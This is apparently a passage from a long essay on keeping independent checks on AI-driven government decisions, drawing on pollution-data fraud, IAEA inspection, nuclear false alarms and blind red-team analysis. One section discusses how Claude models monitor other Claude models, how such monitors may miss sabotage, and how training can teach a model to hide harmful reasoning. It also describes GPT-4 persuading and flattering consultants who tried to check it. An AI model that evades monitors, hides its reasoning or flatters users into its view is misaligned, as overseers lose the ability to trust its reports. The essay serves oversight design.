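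The jump is hard to explain except by earlier misreporting. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump on those dates, so the air hadn't become dirtier, and Greenstone and colleagues point out that the equipment and method for measuring PM10 stayed the same. Under the network, officials could no longer lower a figure or drop the worst hours before sending the data. The network also required 20 hours of readings for a daily average instead of 12, so part of the jump may come from more complete data rather than an end to outright lying, though leaving out the dirtiest hours would also mislead the capital.

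Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024) reproduced the result in *Replication* and found that it held under different ways of allowing for the weather. Under one alternative method, they saw a jump in the satellite data for some of the stations, but it was too small to matter. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) notes that the estimated jump in reported pollution was positive in more than 70% of the cities with their own estimate and averaged about 28 micrograms. Poorer and more polluted cities hid more of their pollution.

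This is probably the strongest evidence against trusting a channel just because people run it. If a Chinese minister in 2011 had had a computer model that used satellite images and estimated much dirtier air than the cities reported, he would have been wrong to believe the cities over the model. City officials were close to the facts and had good instruments, but they also had a reason to lie and could do so unseen. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply after the change, which suggests that the false numbers had led many people to protect themselves too little.

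But automation didn't end the manipulation. Local officials could no longer edit the data, so some changed the air that reached the sensor. They sprayed water near the stations, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, sometimes taking it out when the readings became implausibly low. In 2016, the central government therefore handed the stations to six private companies. It chose them by national tender and paid them itself. Each looked after stations in scattered groups of cities, partly to keep it from getting too close to local officials.

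That design follows most of the lessons from Gujarat, but *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) presents evidence that cities found a way around it. The six companies also sold other equipment and services, which cities could buy. Before the reform, a city had a 12.5% chance of having a contract with the company that would later run its stations. Afterwards, that chance rose by 16.6 percentage points. Once a city had signed such a contract, its stations reported cleaner air although satellites showed no change, and the authorities punished fewer polluting firms within 15 kilometres of a station. By a rough calculation, this undid 65% to 130% of the improvement the reform had brought in those cities.

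Nobody observed a city official asking for lower readings in exchange for a contract, and the cities that signed contracts may have differed from the others in ways the data don't show. But the pattern closely fits the officials' incentives, since contracts increased only in cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. A ministry could stop monitoring companies from selling anything else to the cities they monitor, though Fisman and colleagues suspect that this would have put companies off bidding. It could at least require its inspectors to publish every contract they have with the people they inspect.

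Both Chinese studies used satellite data to check the ground stations. Satellites measure pollution near the ground much less precisely than stations do, and no ministry would want to enforce a limit with them alone. But city officials can't tamper with a satellite, and its data were precise enough to show when the station readings were wrong.

### Seals, swabs and continuity of knowledge

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors can't watch every container of uranium in person, so they leave equipment for months in buildings that the inspected state controls. When they return, they have to authenticate it, which means establishing that each device is the one they installed, that nobody has tampered with it, and that its data describe the material in question.

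After measuring the uranium in a container, an inspector runs a wire through the lid and closes it with a small metal seal. Inside the seal is a unique pattern of marks, which the Agency has already photographed. On a later visit, she removes the seal and the Agency compares the marks with the photograph. An operator could easily cut the wire, but would then have to fit a new seal with the same marks, which is difficult. The Agency keeps its cameras in tamper-evident housings. Digital cameras can also sign each picture cryptographically, so that an altered picture fails a later check. Inspectors can test a radiation detector with a reference source they bring themselves.

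Seals don't help with material that a state never declared. To look for it, inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, which can measure the enrichment of uranium particles too small to see. The laboratories receive the samples under code numbers, so they don't know which country a cloth came from. In 2003, samples from Iran contained highly enriched uranium that Iran hadn't declared. Iran said that the particles had arrived on centrifuge parts bought abroad, and after years of further enquiry the Agency concluded that this explained most of them.

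Between visits, seals and cameras give the Agency continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material has been since it was last measured. If the record breaks, inspectors have to measure everything again. They can then determine how much material is there now, but not when any missing material left or where it went.

Iran shows how quickly this kind of knowledge can disappear. In 2022, it removed many of the Agency's cameras, which left a gap in the record of the centrifuges it was making. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran then suspended cooperation, the remaining inspectors left the country, and the Agency lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. Some seals may well have survived the bombing, but a seal proves nothing until an inspector examines it. Satellites could still photograph lorries and tunnel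 entrances but could not weigh what was inside. Without inspectors, governments had to rely more on imagery and intercepted messages, which AI increasingly helps them sort and interpret.

This kind of inspection works as long as the host lets the inspectors back in. A ministry that wants independent evidence in a crisis should therefore expect to lose its inspectors when the crisis comes, and should keep its own dated copies of everything they have found up to then.

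### When the inspected AI helps with the inspection

When inspectors examine an AI company, the AI under inspection, or a closely related model, may be operating the instruments, which is a problem the IAEA doesn't have. Anthropic uses older Claude models to test new ones and to monitor what Claude does at work.

In February 2026, Anthropic described how it monitored its staff's use of its coding tool, Claude Code. For more than 90% of employees, Claude Opus 4.5 checked at least a tenth of the tool's code edits and commands, together with the steps before each one, for signs of misbehaviour. It raised about 10,000 alerts a week. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 then discarded the common kinds of false alarm and summarised the remaining sessions. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. The researcher could therefore see a full transcript only if one Claude model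 had flagged the session and another had not discarded it.

Anthropic tested the first of these steps. Opus 4.5 caught 91% of 187 artificial sessions that contained subtle attacks, and did even better on three smaller sets. The company didn't run the same test on the filter that follows. If the filter also kept 91% of the real problems, only 83% would get through both steps. Both models come from the same developer, so they may also overlook the same cases, and an overall catch rate doesn't identify which ones.

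People were supposed to provide another check, since Claude Code usually needs an employee's approval to run an unfamiliar command. Anthropic concedes that this review seems weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. Nearly every command is harmless, so staff stop looking carefully, as the depot worker does after checking a thousand good tanks, and most of them let the tool change code without asking.

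Anthropic's reasons for trusting the evaluator models are also partly circular. Besides human review of the models' output, Anthropic relies on Opus 4.5 having behaved as expected in real use. But it knows this partly from its monitoring, some of which Opus 4.5 runs. Reports from users and outside researchers make the argument less circular, and they are probably good at revealing strange behaviour that many people see. They are less likely to reveal that a model scores its successor slightly too generously, because users don't see those scores.

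An outside reviewer can help only if it gets some evidence from outside the organisation it is reviewing. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes one such review in detail. METR examined Anthropic's claim that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, including sabotage of government decisions. Anthropic supplied most of the evidence, including an unredacted draft of its report, a critique by an internal team, sample data from its tests and answers to follow-up questions. METR had also measured the models on its own software tasks, and it had permission to ask Apollo Research, another testing organisation, what it had seen in an early version of Opus 4.

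METR also tried something close to a back-check. It gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, for example that the company hadn't trained the model to conceal an ability. It then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, so that any differences between their accounts and the official ones would give it a reason to investigate further. Anthropic agreed, asked for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately. But by the time of publication METR had done only one interview. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, which is reassuring about that employee's area but is little evidence about the rest of the company.

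One of METR's questions uncovered a mistake. Reviewers often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, to see whether it is planning something harmful. If training penalises bad thoughts in that text, the model may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first told METR that training pressure of this kind had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR was useful here even without instruments of its own, because it had a reason to ask for details that the company had taken for granted. But Anthropic looked for the answer itself, and METR had no direct way to check it. Nor could METR verify the company's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models.

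METR agreed that the risk was low, although it disagreed with several of the arguments. An early version of its review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the issues. Anthropic could check the text before publication but asked for no changes. METR understood this check as a way to protect confidential information, which is reasonable. But if a company can hold back a review, the public can't learn much from all the published ones being fairly favourable.

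This was a friendly inspection by the standards of the Gujarat experiment. The company invited the inspector, chose much of what it saw and risked only embarrassment from a bad result. METR found real problems anyway, which reflects well on both organisations. But a regulator shouldn't count on every company to be this cooperative, especially if a bad result could delay a valuable product.

A law or voluntary pledge that gives outsiders access to an AI company doesn't guarantee them independent evidence either. An inspector working on site could still be reading Claude's summaries of Claude's alerts. The rules would have to specify which evidence must reach her without passing through the company's models. She would need a copy of the raw logs that the company can't alter, some tests scored by people or unrelated models, and conversations with staff she chooses herself.

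Reading raw logs at random will probably miss rare sabotage. A better method is to plant examples of it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. An inspector could add 59 sabotaged sessions to a company's normal traffic, without telling the staff or the models which ones they are, and count how many reach a human reader. If all 59 do, she can be 95% confident that the whole chain misses fewer than one in 20 sessions like them. She or other people should write the sessions, because Claude would include only the kinds of sabotage it thinks of.

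## Human red teams and blind second analyses

An inspector can tell the minister how much fuel is in a tank, but judging whether the neighbouring army is about to attack requires weighing hundreds of pieces of evidence. If an AI weighs them, the minister can confirm that every piece is genuine and still not know whether the conclusion follows, unless people weigh the evidence again.

People can check an AI's work with a red team or a blind second analysis. A red team attacks a plan, a system or a conclusion, so it has to see what it is attacking. In a blind second analysis, another group works from the same evidence and records its own conclusion before it sees the AI's. A ministry that wants both should start with the blind analysis, because people can't forget the AI's conclusion once they have read it.

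### A blind analysis, step by step

For the mobilisation question, the procedure could run as follows:

1. An official writes a question that will have a clear answer, such as whether the neighbour will move two more brigades to within 50 kilometres of the border by 1 March. If the question were whether the neighbour is a threat, everybody could claim afterwards to have been right.
2. A clerk collects raw material, such as officers' handwritten notes and original photographs, without using an AI to choose it.
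3. Three to five analysts read the material in a room with no AI tools. Each writes down a probability before they discuss it, so that the most senior person doesn't set the answer.
4. The team records its conclusion, its probability, the evidence it relied on most and what would change its mind. An aide locks this away together with the AI's analysis, so that neither can adjust to the other.
5. The aide reveals both analyses. The team may change its probability, but it has to write down why and name the document or argument that persuaded it.
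6. The minister receives the team's original answer as well as the revised one.

Collecting the material is probably the hardest step. Four analysts who each read 60 documents a day will read 480 in two days, while the AI may have read 10,000. Giving the analysts the documents the AI cited would reveal which ones it gave weight to and hide whatever it left out. The clerk could instead mix documents drawn at random with some that the collectors think matter. After the reveal, the analysts can read the documents the AI cited, and a red team can start looking for flaws in its argument.

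The team should be free to answer that it doesn't know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice cut the share of questions on which people withheld judgement by about 16 percentage points and the share they got right by about 18 points. It also made them much more confident. Raising the stakes didn't significantly reduce the effect on withholding or accuracy.

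The analysts' previous experience with AI also matters. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified patterns of coloured cells, some with help from an AI that was wrong about one kind of pattern. In the second phase, those who had received help misclassified that kind 24% of the time, compared with 6% for people who had never had help. A warning that the AI could make mistakes reduced the 24% to 15%. Sorting coloured cells is very different from intelligence analysis, but the result suggests choosing at least some analysts who don't use the ministry's AI for this subject every day.

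### Why the team has to answer first

*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study by Kate Kellogg of MIT and colleagues, gives a reason not to let the analysts read the AI's assessment and question the AI about anything that looks doubtful, even though that would be quicker. In the study, which Dylan Walsh describes in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and examined what happened when the consultants tried to check the model's answers.

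When a consultant asked for justification, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics in support of its original recommendation. When pressed further, it apologised, flattered him and promised transparency, but didn't change its conclusion. It then mixed claims about its credibility with more arguments and more friendliness. A consultant trying to check the answer therefore read a longer and longer case for it.

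Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, objects that the study used a model from 2023 and a business case that may not have a correct answer. If it doesn't, a model that defends its answer isn't necessarily misleading anyone. The sample size is also a little unclear. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) puts it at 244 consultants, and the 72 may be only those who tried to check. Newer models may behave differently, but the system under suspicion still answers any question typed into the same chat.

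*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of seeing an AI's judgement before making one's own. In the study, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI gave its own rating, which contradicted the witnesses in the third case. Half the participants saw the AI's rating before giving theirs, and half saw it afterwards.

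In the third case, 66% of the people who judged first got the right answer, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's rating. The people who had judged first then saw the rating and could confirm or change their answers. Only 43% of them were right after this step, which wasn't significantly better than the other group's 34% at the same stage. Of the 74 people who had judged first, only 10 ended up adopting the AI's verdict and 32 chose "medium", so the AI's wrong rating seems to have reduced accuracy mostly by making people unsure of what they could see for themselves.

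The minister therefore needs the team's original answer, because with only the revised one he would lose most of what the blind stage had gained. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, judgements made before seeing a wrong AI answer were again more accurate, and the advantage again disappeared once people saw that answer. All of these people were members of the public judging invented cases, and intelligence analysts might be harder to sway.

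However, AI suggestions can also mislead experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own first estimate, and more weight when they were short of time. They abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong AI one at a rate of about 7%. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. But the AI improved the experts' results overall, and a team that works without it gives up that improvement.

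Answering first can also make people stubborn. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so they were sometimes wrong to stick with their own diagnoses. Recording a diagnosis first didn't take longer overall.

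There is also evidence that order makes little difference. In a randomised trial of diagnosis, *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who received an AI's opinion first scored 3 percentage points higher than those who received it second, a gap that could easily be chance. Both groups did better than clinicians with only conventional resources. But a trial like this measures average performance with an AI that is usually helpful, and an average can hide what happens when the AI is badly wrong, which is when a blind analysis is meant to help.

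### Team B, the Red Cell and Israel's devil's advocates

Intelligence services arranged second opinions long before AI. In 1976, the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let outside experts compete with the agency's analysts to estimate the Soviet Union's strategic forces. The outsiders, known as Team B, saw the same classified material. The most influential of their three panels, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined what the Soviet leaders wanted.

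Team B fairly criticized CIA analysts, who tended to assume that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war the way Americans did. But many of its own claims were wrong. It suggested that the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the actual number. It also found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway. This kind of reasoning can't be disproved, because it treats even missing evidence as support.

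The exercise wasn't blind, since Pipes's panel, known as Team B, spent much of its report attacking the CIA's earlier estimates. Its members were already known for taking a darker view of Soviet intentions, and a Senate committee later criticised this one-sided membership. People still acted on the results. The CIA's estimate that year was gloomier in tone, somebody leaked Team B's conclusions to the press, and several members later held posts in the Reagan administration, which greatly increased military spending.

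The CIA Red Cell is harder to judge. The agency's director, George Tenet, created it within days of the 11 September 2001 attacks to write short papers that challenged conventional thinking. Most of these papers are secret. In one that leaked in 2010, the Red Cell warned that European governments could keep troops in Afghanistan mainly because their voters weren't paying attention, and that this might not last. France withdrew its combat troops early, in 2012, so the warning looks reasonable, but there is no good public evidence that anyone changed a policy because of it. Papers that explore what might happen without giving a probability are also hard to score.

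Having a red team doesn't mean that anyone will use it on the question that matters. The CIA's Red Cell already existed when American intelligence accepted Curveball's story about mobile laboratories. A Senate committee concluded in 2004 that the agencies had failed to use their formal procedures for challenging assumptions about Iraq's weapons. A ministry could avoid this by deciding in advance which questions must get a blind second analysis.

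After Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack in October 1973, Israel's military intelligence created a unit to argue against the prevailing view. Its nickname, *Ipcha Mistabra*, is Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is likely". According to Israeli press reports, the head of the unit warned several times in September 2023 that Hamas might soon start a confrontation, though the reported warnings didn't describe the invasion that followed. Senior officers still believed that Hamas was deterred when it launched the deadliest attack in Israel's history on 7 October.

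Part of the problem may be that everyone knows such a unit is there to object. If it objects to every assessment, its objections carry no more information than the approval of an AI that always says "yes". The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found a related problem in an experiment published in 2001. Groups that heard from a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups that heard from an assigned devil's advocate, and this held for all three versions of the devil's advocate role they tested.

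A blind team has an advantage here because nobody tells it to disagree. If it contradicts the AI, its members have read the evidence differently. But Nemeth's experiment didn't test blind teams, and sincere dissent can fail too. In July 2023, an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched an invasion plan that Israel had obtained. Her warning was sincere and specific, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

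In these cases, an analysis's accuracy had little to do with its influence. Team B was often wrong but had powerful allies, while the more accurate Israeli warnings contradicted what senior officers already believed.

### If the AI is the better forecaster

The most serious objection to a human team is that it no longer adds anything. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) still put people ahead of AI and projected that AI could overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. On September 5 of that year, an AI won the platform's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winning AI's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

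The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, also concluded in July that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, argues that tournaments are not strict tests. Entrants aren't necessarily the best forecasters, and the cup covers only about four months. But the trend is clear enough that a ministry should plan for an AI that forecasts better than its analysts.

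Some questions ministers ask differ from tournament questions. A minister often wants to know what will happen if he sends troops to the border. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AIs did significantly worse on such conditional questions. The experts consulted for that article thought that AI was still behind the best human forecasters on them but would improve gradually. A ministry therefore can't count on human forecasters keeping this advantage for long.

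AI may also argue better than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in text conversations with members of the public. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the political issues and prepared for about eight hours. The AI moved people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them didn't significantly improve their results. In another experiment, AI raised about three times as much money for a charity as professional fundraisers did.

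The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

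The participants were strangers discussing politics rather than analysts with original documents, but a ministry can easily apply the result. When the AI's analysis is revealed, it should be no longer than the team's, and the analysts should read it on paper instead of chatting with the system. They should also have time to look up each claim. A team with two days to examine 12 claims is in a much better position than one with 15 minutes to answer 37.

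Even if the AI forecasts better, the team can still help if its errors fall elsewhere, like those of the human channel in the mobilisation example. Suppose that the AI's typical error is *σ<sub>A</sub>*, the team's is *σ<sub>H</sub>*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*. If neither errs systematically in one direction, the best weighted average of their estimates has a typical error of

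$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_A^2\,\sigma_H^2\,(1-\rho^2)}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_H^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_H}}$$

Adding the team improves the estimate whenever *ρ*, the correlation between the team's errors and the AI's, is less than *σ<sub>A</sub>*/*σ<sub>H</sub>*, the ratio of the AI's typical error to the team's. If the team's errors are typically 50% larger than the AI's, the correlation must be below 0.67. With a correlation of 0.3, the best weighted average gives the team a weight of 23% and reduces the error by about 7%. A second AI as accurate as the first would achieve the same reduction if their errors correlated at 0.74, as Claude's and Gemini's do on forecasting questions.

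The best evidence that human teams make different errors from AI models comes from medicine. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, found that groups combining physicians and language models diagnosed written cases more accurately than groups of only physicians or only models. They attribute this to people and models making different kinds of errors. Encouragingly, physicians contributed even when the models were no less accurate than they were.

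But written medical cases have known answers, and nobody was trying to deceive the models. There seems to be no published measurement of how often an AI-free team of analysts and a leading AI are wrong about the same intelligence questions, so the correlation of 0.3 is only a guess. It could be much higher if the analysts and the AI read the same planted documents. Tournaments don't provide this measurement, because many of the human entrants already use AI for research. A ministry could collect its own evidence by scoring the sealed probabilities from its analysts and the AI against what happened, but it would need many ordinary questions to learn much, and the results might not apply to questions about war.

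Forecasting tournaments test AIs that their developers built to win, so the results don't show whether the AI in a particular ministry is reporting honestly. If an outsider has tampered with that AI, or it has aims of its own, its skill makes a false report more convincing. A team of mediocre forecasters who have read the original cables may notice that the AI omitted one.

### Giving the team its own AI

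A human team can read only a small part of the evidence, so the ministry might give the team its own AI. This AI should come from a different developer, run on equipment that the first AI's supplier doesn't control, and work from its own copy of the raw material. It should never see the first AI's output. Kellogg and colleagues similarly recommend that companies check facts outside the chat and use separate "judge agents" to criticise another AI's work.

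An assisted team would probably be more accurate on average. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who formed their own view and then received an AI's opinion scored 6.8 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources. The assisted team could also search all 10,000 documents for something the first AI had missed, a search that would take the four analysts about six weeks.

A red team that uses its own AI is less independent than one that works without AI. AI models from different developers share many of their errors, and the team's own AI could anchor its judgement as easily as the ministry's could. If both AIs wrongly report a mobilisation, the analysts may find their own doubts harder to defend than if only one had. The minister would then hear a second opinion that sounds human but comes partly from a second AI. Nobody seems to have compared red teams with and without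 AI on the same questions, so it is unknown how much independence is lost.

The ministry can get some of both by adding a stage. The team first seals an answer reached without AI. It then uses its own AI to search the full archive, reads the original of whatever the AI finds, and seals a second answer before seeing the ministry's analysis. The AI should supply documents rather than probabilities, because the analysts can read a railway timetable that nobody had noticed but have no source to look up for an estimate that war is 80% likely.

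## What to do when the independent channel contradicts the AI

The analysts' sealed answer or a call from the officer at the border will eventually contradict the ministry's AI. If nobody has decided beforehand what happens next, whoever notices the contradiction has to persuade busy superiors that a normally reliable system is wrong. The sub-postmasters who disputed Horizon's figures were in that position, and they could only call a helpline.

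### A rule fixed in advance

The ministry first has to define what counts as a contradiction. For the fuel reserves, it might be any tank where the ledger and the AI differ by more than 5%. The ministry also has to decide when the lack of a sighting counts. If the officer has seen no trains on the railway, this contradicts the AI only when he was watching and the trains should have passed by now.

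The rule must also specify who is told of the contradiction. The officer could ring a duty official who is authorised to wake the minister and whose calls aren't screened or summarised by an AI. This official shouldn't also be planning the military response. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) recommended keeping the job of judging whether the country is under attack separate from the job of responding, though they admitted that the question had received little formal study.

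The ministry can work out how long to wait by counting back from the deadline. If the neighbour could attack in 72 hours and a defending brigade needs 48 hours to get into position, the minister has 24 hours to look for more evidence. The rule should specify that evidence in advance, such as a visit to a particular railway bridge by somebody who has heard neither the AI's answer nor the independent channel's. If people choose the evidence after the contradiction appears, each side will prefer whatever it expects to support its view.

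The best-documented examples of such rules come from nuclear early warning, because officers have had to apply them within minutes while their screens showed convincing signs of an attack.

### Two sensors that rely on different physics

US satellites look for the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor, while ground radars track the missile. Dual phenomenology means requiring both kinds of sensor to detect an attack before treating it as real. Sunlight on a cloud may look like a rocket motor to an infrared sensor, but it won't produce a radar track.

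Radars make their own mistakes. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, describes a 4 a.m. call on 3 October 1979. One of three West Coast radars had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had actually detected part of an old rocket that was about to fall out of orbit.

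The system also had a safeguard against faults in its central computers. NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, analysed data from all the sensors and sent the results to three other command posts. One of these belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the newest submarine-warning radars also sent their data directly to all four posts. A SAC officer could therefore compare NORAD's account of a submarine attack with data that hadn't passed through NORAD's computers.

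Officers resolved doubtful signals in conferences with several levels of escalation. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers held 147 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, or about two a week. They moved up to the next level, a threat assessment conference, only four times, and had never convened the highest level, which includes the president.

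An AI that merges all the sensor readings into one verdict could remove much of the benefit of having independent channels. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) describes Chinese military research on merging sensor data this way. Merging reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and still works if one fails, but an officer who sees only "97% likely to be a missile" can't tell whether the radar detected anything. Richter and Tom concede that outsiders can't say with high confidence whether China requires two kinds of sensor to agree, but they would take separate assessments for each kind as a sign that it does. A minister's briefing should likewise show what each channel found before it gives a combined probability.

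### The NORAD alarm of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US documents. Press reports blamed a staff member for loading a training tape. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because software simulating an attack to test the computers had somehow got into the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

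Defence secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to Carter in a memo that Odom passed on in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* adds some timings.

| Time since the first warning | What officers saw or decided |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | NORAD's display shows a mass attack, and the other command posts receive it |
| Under 1 minute | Officers at SAC and the Pentagon notice that the direct sensor data don't fit |
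| About 1 minute | NORAD staff begin to notice inconsistencies too |
| 3 minutes | The test data stop |
| Under 6 minutes | A threat assessment conference concludes that the warning is false |
| 8 minutes | NORAD is confident that no attack is under way |

The last two times may refer to different decisions, or the sources may simply disagree.

The display showed more than 200 missiles launched from submarines, but the radars detected none of them and the satellites detected no launches. This was strong evidence that the display was wrong, because both kinds of sensor were working normally and should already have detected an attack of that size. Missiles launched from the Soviet Union take about 30 minutes to arrive, so officers would have had 22 to 24 minutes left. They might have had no time left if submarines had launched the missiles near the coast, because one US warning system gave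 only three to seven minutes' notice of such launches.

While officers were still checking, fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without him on board. Brown wrote that nobody had raised the alert level of the nuclear forces, but *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) says that bomber crews went to their planes. Brown was better placed to know, although he also wanted to reassure Carter. Wright points out that relations with Moscow were fairly calm, which made officers sceptical from the start. If the radars had picked up an unrelated Soviet test launch during a crisis, the two kinds of sensor might have seemed to agree.

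### A faulty chip and a late correction

On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip began replacing zeros with twos in the messages that NORAD sent. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, more. NORAD told SAC by telephone that it had no sign of any launch, but the SAC crews started their engines because the duty officer's instructions were to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack. After a second false alarm on 6 June, SAC changed the rule so that, under most conditions, the duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with the direct data before alerting the bombers.

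NORAD also could not see the messages its own computers were sending, so it added a display that showed them. A ministry can copy this cheaply by showing each officer how the AI summarised his report.

Former CIA director Robert Gates recounts that Odom phoned Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then phoned again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom phoned a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, since that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington and a figure of 2,200 fits the faulty chip. On either date, Brzezinski heard the alarm twice before he heard the evidence against it. Anyone who passes on a warning should have to say in the same call what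 the other channels show.

### Colonel Petrov's decision in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from new Soviet satellites. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reports that the system showed one American missile launch, then two, and eventually five. The satellite, the sun and a US missile base in Montana were almost exactly in line, so high clouds had probably reflected sunlight into the sensor.

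Petrov decided that the alarm was false and took no action. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that Soviet ground radar showed nothing unusual. But the radars couldn't detect a missile until it rose above the horizon, about 15 minutes before impact, whereas the satellites could give about 30 minutes' warning. For roughly the first 15 minutes, the radar would have shown nothing whether or not the attack was real. Forden and colleagues don't give the exact time of Petrov's decision, but if he made it in that period, the lack of radar detections gave him no evidence either way.

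Petrov relied mainly on his belief that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He was right, but a small first strike against Soviet command posts could have looked the same. His superiors could have waited for the radars and still had up to 15 minutes to respond.

Petrov believed that investigators later tried to make him a scapegoat. An organisation that wants people to report contradictions has to protect those who follow the rule, even when they are wrong. The Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the American missile fields from a different angle, which would expose a reflection. This wasn't dual phenomenology, because both satellites used infrared.

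### Confirmation by a route the other side chose

The early-warning officers could check an alarm through channels that engineers had installed long before it sounded. Companies often seek confirmation only once they have doubts, and then let the party they doubt provide the channel for checking.

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably didn't exist. It had claimed that trustees held the money, most recently at two banks in the Philippines. According to press reports, its auditor, EY, had for several years relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking a Singapore bank directly about an earlier set of accounts. When somebody asked the two Philippine banks, they replied that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents were false. The auditor should have found the banks'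 contact details itself and asked someone at each bank senior enough to search its records.

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer and asked for secret payments. The employee suspected fraud, but then joined a video call with what looked like several colleagues, all of them deepfakes, and sent about $25 million in 15 transfers. Contacting head office later exposed the fraud. The employee had asked for confirmation, but the fraudsters had arranged the call that provided it. A rule that large payments must wait until the employee has called a number from the company's own directory could have prevented the loss, and would probably have delayed the payments by only an hour.

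### Veto, concurrence and review

An independent channel can have three kinds of authority over an action the AI recommends. With a veto, the action goes ahead unless the channel's evidence contradicts it. If the channel must concur, the action waits until the channel's evidence supports it. Under a review rule, any disagreement between the channel and the AI, in either direction, goes to people who look for more evidence.

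A veto and a concurrence rule give the same result when the channel always provides an answer, but human channels often don't. Suppose that the minister faces 1,000 situations like the mobilisation example, and the neighbour is mobilising in 200 of them. The AI is right 95% of the time and the officer 80%, and their errors are independent. Reviewers reach the right answer in 90% of the cases they see. When the officer doesn't answer, the review rule defaults to the AI's answer. The table also includes a rule under which a "yes" from either source is enough.

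| Rule for acting | Missed mobilisations / false alarms if the officer always answers | Missed mobilisations / false alarms if he answers half the time |
|---|---|---|
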